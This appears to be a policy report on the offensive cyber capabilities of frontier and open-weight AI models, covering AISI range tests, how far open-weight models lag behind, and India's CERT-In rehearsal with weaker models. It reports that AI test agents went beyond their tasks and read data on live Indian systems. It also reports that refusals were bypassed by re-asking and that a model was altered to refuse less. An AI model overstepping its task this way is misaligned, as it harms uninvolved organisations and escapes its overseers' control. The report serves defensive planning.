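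Sol and Astra also differed outside AISI's simulations. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. This makes it less likely that the gap between the models came from a peculiarity of Zero Energy.

### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

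The test made the attack easier than it would be in practice, partly because AISI disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users need separate verification for its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. These restrictions matter much more for an attacker with an ordinary account than for one who has stolen the model.

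The range also had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond, which is probably the most important limit on the result. The median run took more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert team to cut off an intruder it had spotted, though many government offices have nobody watching for intrusions overnight. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said such attacks would be detectable but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

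AISI misconfigured a router, which gave the models a further advantage. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the models can break into a network, though it is good evidence of what they can do once inside. AISI plans to fix the fault and to test starting points both outside and inside the network.

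AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well with the simulation. The machines' security updates stopped at a date before September 2026. Either condition might have helped a model trying to obtain a password. But many real organisations are months behind on updates.

Other conditions could have made the test harder or easier. Zero Energy's network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services for logins and security. It also had no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a large ministry. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The goal was also narrow, so the result does not show whether a model could go on to steal large amounts of data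 or shut down a service.

Some test conditions, such as the lack of internet access, probably limited the models' performance. AISI also said that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It treats the scores as a minimum: another tester might get more out of the same models, but could not show that they are less capable than this under the same conditions. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker.

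The NCSC published its own reading of the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems a fair reading. The caveats weaken the case that a well-run, closely monitored network would be breached, but they offer little reassurance to an organisation that installs updates late and has nobody monitoring its network overnight.

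AISI's failed prediction should also make other governments cautious about their own forecasts. Its staff had early access to models, had built the range themselves, and had raised their forecasts repeatedly during 2026, yet capability still grew faster than they expected. A ministry working from published reports has less information and gets it later. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but didn't publish the result until 1 December. It published its GPT-6 Astra result about three months after that model's release.

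### What a reader government still lacks

AISI's reports can help a foreign government decide how urgently to act and which assumptions to drop, but they don't identify the flaws in that government's own systems. Even Britain, which has the best access to AISI's findings, had to look for flaws in its own systems separately. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* states that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use, and that a high score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

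The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to scan public code repositories from across the British government. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with the teams, which built their own tools instead of following one set method. AISI also tested whether models could find configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, as described in its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

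Work like this produces a list of specific faults that someone can fix right away. A government without the strongest models cannot get such a list for its tax portal or its hospitals from AISI's reports. It has to test those systems with whatever models it can obtain, or persuade someone with better access to test them.

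## How far behind are the models anyone can run?

In July 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier, according to AISI. A government without access to the newest closed models can rehearse with an open-weight model instead, but a longer lag makes this a weaker test. A shorter lag also carries a risk, because attackers can download the same model and will sooner have capabilities that only approved organisations have today.

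### How to calculate a lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on the same test. For example, OpenAI released its closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reached several of the same scores, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* counts this as a lag of about 4.3 months.

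The closed model in this comparison may be much weaker than the newest closed model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on a general index of AI performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60. Nobody could yet measure that nine-point gap in months, because no open-weight model had reached 60.

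The method also assumes that the testers included every important model. If they left out a closed model that would have reached the score earlier, the method underestimates the lag.

The measured gap can shift by a week or two depending on whether a model is dated from its announcement or from the publication of its weights. An attacker who wants a private copy has to wait for the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

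### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at release.

The main test used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need:

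| Level | Typical experience in cybersecurity | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little, but a technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest cyber models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

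A low token limit could have distorted the comparison by holding back some models more than others, so AISI repeated the test with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. It found the same closest matches.

CAISI, the American institute, used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 on a par with Opus 4.6 in cyber capability (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It combined several benchmarks with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A gap of 400 points on CAISI's scale means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points below it solves about one in eleven.

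The open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

On the range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not match Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models of its time. It therefore lagged by at least seven months there, so AISI's headline of "4 to 7 months" slightly understates the lag.

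AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Even so, a government that wants to rehearse a whole attack should probably assume the longer lag, because the short tasks do not test whether a model can carry a plan through.

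The lag seems to have shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched only closed models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run:

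| Closed model and open-weight match | Full-length range run | Average task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. At these prices, someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one run of Opus 4.5. Repeated runs would help with tasks that the model solves occasionally, but much less with an attack in which it gets stuck at the same step every time.

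Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its test setup to them.

### Newer figures for GLM-5.3

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated the lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Barry works at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch's Cyber ECI, the cyber version of its general Capabilities Index, combines a model's test results into a single score. GLM-5.3 had the highest Cyber ECI score of any open-weight model, a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

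A planner could conclude from the six-to-seven-month figure either that a downloadable model has caught up with Mythos Preview or that none has, depending on the date the months are counted back from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from that date gives March or April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview.

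Anthropic's own tests suggest that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, GLM-5.3 was a little over four months behind. It also took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks from Anthropic's internal benchmark, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none of them.

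Anthropic used these results to argue that releasing the weights was dangerous. It competes with Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful. Anthropic also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused fewer harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work.

GLM-5.3 was much further behind on longer attacks. The testing company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios that required planning an attack and carrying it out in several stages, and it completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, as Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* notes. Irregular first saw a similar progression in GPT-5.2, a closed model from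 December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 often relied on code it remembered from training when it looked for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. This recall contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, but if an open-weight model does it more, tests on public code will understate how far it lags on a ministry's private software.

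In CAISI's coding tests, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview varied widely with the benchmark. GLM-5.2's score was 84 per cent of Mythos Preview's on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 52 per cent on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Memorisation of the public benchmark may explain part of the difference, but PortBench is also harder, and weaker models tend to fall further behind on hard tasks.

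A later comparison found a smaller gap. The testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED, a DeepSeek model reached 73 per cent of the objectives, and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model for approved users, reached 81 per cent. On the harder network, where the models had to get from one company's systems into another's, DeepSeek's model reached 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's reached 27. A DeepSeek run cost $2 to $3, and a GPT-6 Sol run cost $17 to $46.

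The newest lag figures measure general performance, not cyber skill. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Planners cannot safely infer how far a model lags in cyber capabilities from how far it lags in general capabilities. Epoch AI measured an average general lag of four months from January 2026, shorter than the cyber lag it found for GLM-5.3. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Its general capabilities matched those of GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier, but its cyber capabilities lagged by only four months.

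### Four measures of the same gap

In July, the British and American institutes directly measured how far the open-weight model Kimi K3 was behind the current frontier. Its performance ranged from zero to 60 per cent of the leading models' performance. A lag expressed in months does not show the size of this gap.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for milestones such as reaching the faulty code or crashing the program. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

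The assessment gives Kimi K3's ExploitBench score as 32 per cent, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The results on both tests were:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Kimi K3 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% | 42% |
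| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | About 15% |
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | 0% |

The share falls as the measure gives less credit for partial success. A run that stops halfway through an attack still counts as 16 steps toward the model's average, but it doesn't count as a complete run.

Small differences in how reliably models complete each step can also lead to large differences in how often they complete a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each succeeds or fails independently. A model that succeeds at 99 per cent of steps would complete the attack 72 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds at 95 per cent would complete it 19 per cent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, so these numbers are only an illustration.

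The completion ratio is also the least precise. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The result on severe exploits is more certain, because the model was tested on 41 flaws and failed on all of them. If it could reach code execution on, say, a fifth of such flaws, it would be very unlikely to fail on all 41.

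The average number of steps completed helps a planner judge how much of an attack a rehearsal would cover, and complete runs help judge whether the model could take over a weakly defended network on its own. The code-execution results matter most for widely used software such as browsers. None of the four measures shows how many unknown flaws the model would find in a government's own code, because ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and AISI built the attack route into The Last Ones.

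Even the lag in months depends on the rule for choosing which closed model to compare. Kimi K3 averaged one step more than Opus 4.6, the best public model in AISI's March tests. If Opus 4.6 is the closest match, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. yaroslavvb's rule requires a match that scores at least as high as the open-weight model. That match is Mythos Preview, which shortens the lag to just over three months, even though Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, five more than Kimi K3. When closed models have just made a large jump, this rule can therefore make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is.

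The institutes call their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. As in AISI's other cyber tests, the American models ran without their outer safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

Frontier models have also improved since July. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's July study, ahead of Mythos 5. Sol then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved. Kimi K3's shares would probably be lower if measured against Astra.

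### From months to task length

A planner can convert a lag into a rough estimate of how much shorter the proxy model's tasks have to be. AISI's time horizon, which measures task length, grows roughly exponentially. If it doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in L months. An open-weight model that is L months behind therefore has a horizon equal to this fraction of the current closed frontier's:

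relative task length = 2^(−L/D)

AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, 4.7 and 8 months, give:

| Lag | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% | 71% |
| 6 months | 41% | 59% |
| 7 months | 36% | 55% |
| 10 months | 23% | 42% |

With a seven-month lag and the faster doubling time, a proxy could handle tasks about a third as long as those the frontier model could handle at the same reliability. It would not necessarily find a third as many flaws.

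These percentages are illustrative, because the lag and the doubling time come from different tests. The formula also assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's trend, so a proxy was probably weaker relative to them than the table suggests.

Another study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, measures both the lag and the doubling time with the same tests. According to an online summary of the study, GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, lags by 5.7 months, and the doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months. The best closed models in the study succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert a little over three hours. The formula gives half that length for GLM-5, which would be about an hour and a half.

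The same summary suggests that a government could easily lose more capability by giving its proxy too few tokens than it loses through the lag. When the researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, this time with 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, such a gain would otherwise take about ten months. A larger token budget would also help the frontier model, so the extra tokens would not necessarily close the gap.

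A shorter lag does not necessarily make open-weight models a closer proxy for the frontier, because the formula also depends on how fast capability doubles. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. If capability was doubling every 8 months that year, open-weight models' task length was 42 to 59 per cent of the frontier's. In 2026 the lag was shorter, but with a doubling time of 4.7 months the figure was slightly worse, at 36 to 55 per cent. If the doubling time was already 4.7 months in 2025, the figure that year was only 23 to 41 per cent, and open-weight models have since moved closer to the frontier. This seems more likely, because AISI measured the faster trend from late 2024.

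### How soon attackers may catch up

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar capability without the safeguards. Adding the lag to a closed model's release date gives a rough estimate of when that time ends.

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, and four to seven months after that is early August to early November 2026. Anthropic's forecast for other companies was later, between December 2026 and June 2027.

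GLM-5.3 came out in August, near the start of the earlier window. It did almost as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests but completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 longer attacks. Planners should therefore expect attackers to gain some of a frontier model's capabilities before others. Attackers will probably be able to produce exploits for known flaws before they can reliably attack whole networks.

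The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in early September, gives January to April 2027. This estimate is more speculative, because Astra was a large advance over Sol and nobody knows whether open-weight developers will repeat that advance as quickly.

Attackers can already do a lot with the models they have. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A ministry that uses Firefox therefore needs to install updates quickly, even if no open-weight model has matched the frontier.

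The preparation time also helps only defenders who have access to the closed model during it. Some Project Glasswing partners could use the whole period, but CERT-In reportedly got access in early November, when even the longest period AISI estimated for 2026 was running out.

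## How did India rehearse with weaker models?

CERT-In, India's national cyber response team, built a closed test environment where it used AI models it already had access to to search Indian companies' systems for flaws. The government described the exercise in July 2026, while it was still negotiating access to Claude Mythos, a stronger model. It wanted CERT-In to fix as many flaws as possible and practise the work before Mythos arrived. CERT-In received Mythos around the start of November, but officials have published very little about what the rehearsal achieved.

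### The bank meeting in April

On 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met the heads of India's commercial banks. The IT minister, the head of CERT-In and central bank officials also attended. India had a lot to protect. People there made 18.3 billion digital payments in March 2025 alone, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Mapping India’s Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (2025).

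Sitharaman told the banks to hire the best security specialists they could find and to report suspicious activity to CERT-In immediately, according to Mint's *FM Nirmala Sitharaman asks banks to bolster cyber defences*. She wanted banks and agencies to share information about threats in real time. She also asked the Indian Banks' Association, the industry's trade body, to set up a joint system for responding to attacks.

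The banks could do all of this without Mythos, and the requests were general because the government knew little about the model. Sitharaman said that "not much is known" about it (Kalinga TV, *Union Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman speaks on AI risks in banks*, 2026). She put the chairman of the State Bank of India in charge of the joint effort and said the banks would look at using AI to counter the threat.

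CERT-In followed with written advice on 26 April, telling organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours and to assume that attackers could exploit any newly published flaw within hours (ETV Bharat, *CERT-In Warns Indian Organisations, MSMEs, And Individuals Of AI-Driven Cyber Threats*, 2026). In a 38-page blueprint dated 25 May, CERT-In (2026) added that periodic security checks were no longer enough on their own.

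### Did Indian agencies get Mythos in June?

The government was also asking for the model itself. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, the press named four Indian government bodies as recipients. Two were the IT ministry's CERT-In and the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. The third was the telecommunications department's Digital Intelligence Platform, which coordinates work against telecom fraud. The fourth was the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre, which protects power stations among other things and comes under the National Security Advisor.

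Reports disagree about whether these bodies ever had the model:

- On 5 June the summary of Aryan (2026), in *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost*, had the agencies about "to get limited access". In the text of the same article, Business Standard wrote that they had already received it.
- On 7 June The Indian Express used a headline in which the agencies were "set to get access", but wrote in the article that they were "understood to have received" it.
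- On 3 July Aryan (2026), in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats*, reported that Indian agencies had briefly used Anthropic's latest models before the US restrictions stopped them.
- On 13 July Mint wrote that the government had yet to get an official licence to use Mythos. The same day, Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*, repeated that the four bodies had received access and then lost it.
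- In November The Indian Express described CERT-In as having been only "in contention" for access in June.

Some of the confusion probably arose because a newly listed agency could not log in until it had met Anthropic's security requirements. On 12 June, only ten days after the expansion, a US directive barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models.

However, the directive does not fully explain a loss of access, because it did not cover Mythos Preview, the older model that Anthropic had offered the June partners. The Indian agencies may have already moved to Mythos 5, one of the two newer models, or Anthropic may have stopped admitting foreign partners as a precaution.

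Anthropic most likely selected the agencies in early June, and some of them probably used a Mythos model for a few days at most. By mid-July, India had no working access. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, said on 13 July that the government was still negotiating with the companies and with American officials. He blamed US export controls, which Washington had formally lifted two weeks earlier. But Mythos 5 was still limited to American organisations, so India still could not use it.

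### CERT-In's test environment

Krishnan described the test environment at the same event, the launch of a CERT-In report on digital threats to banks. Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too* quotes him calling it "a sort of a sandbox or a 'war room'", so the two names in the press appear to refer to one facility. NDTV Profit's *Looking At Sandbox AI Model With 60-70% of Mythos Capabilities* quotes him as saying India was only "looking to set up" a sandbox. But the other reports describe CERT-In already using it, and by the end of July a minister had told parliament that CERT-In was offering assessments there.

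CERT-In runs the platform itself and took about six months to build it, according to Mint. Work would therefore have started around January, about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So CERT-In probably began with a more general plan to use AI to find flaws, and later made it a rehearsal for Mythos.

CERT-In uses the models to look for flaws in software and code in a closed environment, then alerts the affected companies so they can patch the flaws. Krishnan said the agency was testing "popular platforms". CERT-In's director general, Sanjay Bahl, told Mint that it was working with leading state-owned companies in financial services, which fits the concern in April about banks. In parliament, the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada described assessments of "public-facing digital assets", which would include websites and other systems that anyone can reach over the internet.

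It is less clear whether CERT-In tested the government's own systems. Krishnan said another body, the National Informatics Centre, was mainly responsible for protecting them.

Krishnan called the exercise a "dry run". CERT-In would find and fix a significant share of the flaws without Mythos and work out how to use such a model securely before it had one. He also said the most sensitive code would have to stay on computers inside India. That is possible with an open-weight model but normally not with a closed one such as Mythos.

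According to Mint, Krishnan said the models in the sandbox could produce "about 60%" of Mythos's overall performance. Other outlets reported 60 to 70 per cent. Krishnan presented the figure as CERT-In's estimate. Aryan reports the range as a share of what frontier models in general can do, citing Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as examples. None of the reports explains what the percentage measures, and the results for Kimi K3 showed that the choice of measure matters a great deal.

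CERT-In also rehearsed with people, running ten exercises in June and July on attacks that use frontier AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, taking steps*. The 1,470 participants came from 345 organisations in sectors including power, telecoms, banking, transport and health, an average of about four per organisation. That is enough to train a few key staff but not a whole security team.

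### What CERT-In has not published

The public statements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the exercise:

- **The models.** Krishnan mentioned "open-source and other models" without naming any. If the others include closed commercial models, CERT-In may already have been sending some code to outside servers.
- **The yardstick.** CERT-In has not said which tests, if any, produced the figure of 60 per cent, or how it compared its models with one it apparently could not use.
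- **The flaws found.** There is no total, no breakdown by severity and no count of false alarms.
- **The share fixed.** Bahl said that most companies follow CERT-In's advisories and that the agency often penalises those that ignore its notices. He gave no compliance rate.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because naming a bank with an open flaw would help attackers. But CERT-In could publish totals without revealing where the flaws are, as Anthropic did in May for the open-source software it had scanned. Those totals would show whether patching was as slow in India, and other governments considering a test environment could see what one had produced.

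The British government teams that scanned public code with frontier models worked under easier conditions than CERT-In. They had less reason to worry about showing the code to an outside company, because anyone could already read it. CERT-In had weaker models and was examining companies' systems, where confidentiality matters more.

### Plans for a unified command

Several parts of the Indian government share responsibility for getting the flaws that CERT-In finds fixed. Before September 2024, no single ministry was in charge of cybersecurity. Carnegie Endowment describes ministries fighting over control, including reports that the home ministry wanted to take over CERT-In. An amendment that month gave cybersecurity to the IT ministry, cybercrime to the home ministry and telecom networks to the telecommunications department. The National Security Council Secretariat, which serves the prime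 minister's office, became responsible for overall coordination.

In early July 2026 the government was considering a new command centre for AI threats, according to Aryan, who cites unnamed officials. The centre would come under the IT ministry, coordinate preparations across the central and state governments, and make sure that they put the latest security measures in place on time. Its members would come from government, universities and frontier AI companies, and a new AI law would give it its powers.

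The officials argued that the time available to react to an attack would shrink drastically within months. According to an industry report cited by Mint, in the last financial year attackers took an average of 44 days to exploit an unknown vulnerability, down from 745 days four years earlier.

It is unclear how the new centre would fit with the existing bodies. Ten days after Aryan's article, Bahl denied that there was any confusion, saying that the Secretariat is at the top and CERT-In leads on incident reports and investigations. If he is right, the country may need faster decisions more than another coordinating body. Otherwise, a command under one ministry would still need cooperation from agencies that answer to others, unless the new law gave it power over them.

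The law did not seem close. In early November the IT ministry was still preparing a consultation paper on AI rules, and its officials wanted each sector's regulators to take the lead because risks differ so much between sectors, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. For finance, an inter-ministerial group was already drafting a cybersecurity strategy with more than 50 recommendations, including common standards for reporting incidents, as Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus* reported in July.

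### AI agents in Indian companies' systems

On 15 October CERT-In issued a warning, rated "Critical", that AI agents had broken into Indian organisations. An agent is a program built on an AI model that can pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and the internet, without a person directing each step. Mint's *India issues first ever AI agent cyber-attack warning* (2026) calls the warning the government's first official acknowledgement of this threat.

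Some of the agents belonged to AI companies that were testing their own models. The companies told CERT-In that the agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached live Indian systems, where they read business records, personal data and confidential material. According to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*, none of the affected organisations noticed until the companies told them.

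CERT-In did not name the companies, but The Indian Express reported that they were Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had announced in July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had hacked three organisations during tests. It did not say where those organisations were, so it is unclear whether any were Indian.

CERT-In also found criminals using freely available AI hacking tools to attack Indian targets for money. These tools cut the time an attack took from days to hours. The Quint's *AI Agents Are Exposing India’s Cybersecurity Weak Spots* adds that the criminals returned within days to victims who had only partly fixed their systems.

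The AI companies' agents used passwords and keys that people had left in configuration files and public code, and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions, so they did not need sophisticated methods. A manager at the security company Acronis points out in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026) that an intruder with a valid password may not set off an alarm. In The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*, Sandeep Shukla, who directs a technology institute in Hyderabad, blamed the organisations for "failing to do their job".

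That criticism is fair about the victims' defences, but the AI companies were also responsible for keeping their tests away from other people's systems. India could not count on finding out when the companies failed to do so. In these cases, CERT-In relied on them to search their own records and report what they found. *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026) calls the response an early test of whether New Delhi and Washington can manage frontier AI risk together.

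The incidents also suggest that a test environment should look for leaked passwords as well as errors in code. A search for code errors can miss a password that an employee has posted online, which may be easier to use than any zero-day. CERT-In told organisations to search their code for such passwords and keys, replace any that had leaked and keep activity logs for 180 days. A government can require all of this without a frontier model, and an older model could do much of the searching.

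The most direct consequence so far may be a high-level review of the damage to Indian companies. The IT ministry was planning one, according to reports cited by The Quint. A senior official had blamed unchanged default passwords and passwords stored as readable text, and thought small businesses were especially exposed. But CERT-In's work on the sandbox had concentrated on large companies, according to the July reports.

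### Mythos arrives in November

On 3 November IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos, five months after the first reports that it had been chosen. It is unclear from the reports whether CERT-In received Mythos Preview or the newer Mythos 5. The sources expected a slow start, telling the Press Trust of India that "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

CERT-In began with controlled experiments on small datasets and did not let Mythos scan sensitive systems extensively. A senior official told The Indian Express that the agency did not want to expose large amounts of sensitive government and infrastructure data to a model on someone else's servers.

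Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी*, which relays a report by the news site Moneycontrol, says CERT-In had not connected any external devices to its Mythos test environment. This keeps the model away from other Indian systems, but if the model runs abroad, CERT-In still has to send any data it wants examined out of India.

Krishnan had raised the problem of foreign servers in July, before the October incidents. He had wanted the most sensitive code to stay on machines inside India, which the November arrangement apparently did not allow. The incidents may have made officials more careful, particularly if one of the companies responsible supplied Mythos, but no one has reported that they did.

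The rehearsal may not have prepared CERT-In well for this difficulty. An agency that runs open-weight models on its own computers can practise finding flaws, checking them and alerting the owners, but it does not have to decide which parts of a bank's code to send to an American company. Unless CERT-In also practised with models hosted elsewhere, it had to make those decisions for the first time in November.

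CERT-In kept testing other models after Mythos arrived, to avoid depending on a single supplier. Aaj Tak reports that these models have 80 to 85 per cent of Mythos's capability, up from the 60 to 70 per cent that officials gave in July. Better models had come out since then, including GLM-5.3 in August, so some improvement is plausible. But without a published method of measurement, nobody outside the agency can tell how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from a change in how the figure was estimated.

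CERT-In also still needs the weaker models for code that it is unwilling to send abroad, which for now it can examine only with models it runs itself. This code is likely to come from the systems where a flaw would do the most harm, such as those that run payments or the power grid. Meanwhile, CERT-In could use Mythos on code that is already public, as the British teams did with their models, and learn how well it works without revealing secrets.

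## What can a test with a weaker model show?

A test with a proxy model can show that a system has flaws. Once a person confirms a flaw that the proxy found, fixing it helps, because a stronger model could probably find it too. But a test that finds no flaws does not show that the system is sound, because a stronger model might find flaws that the proxy missed.

### What a finding or a clean result is worth

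A weaker model may find flaws that a stronger one misses. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and harness on one piece of production software whose flaws nobody had yet published. Together the combinations found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best model, GLM-5.3, found only 60.4 per cent of them over two runs, and 14.3 per cent of the flaws were found by just one model. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, says it found several in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic did not report. Anthropic has withheld most of its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos missed those flaws. This hardly matters to a defender, who needs to fix a confirmed flaw either way.

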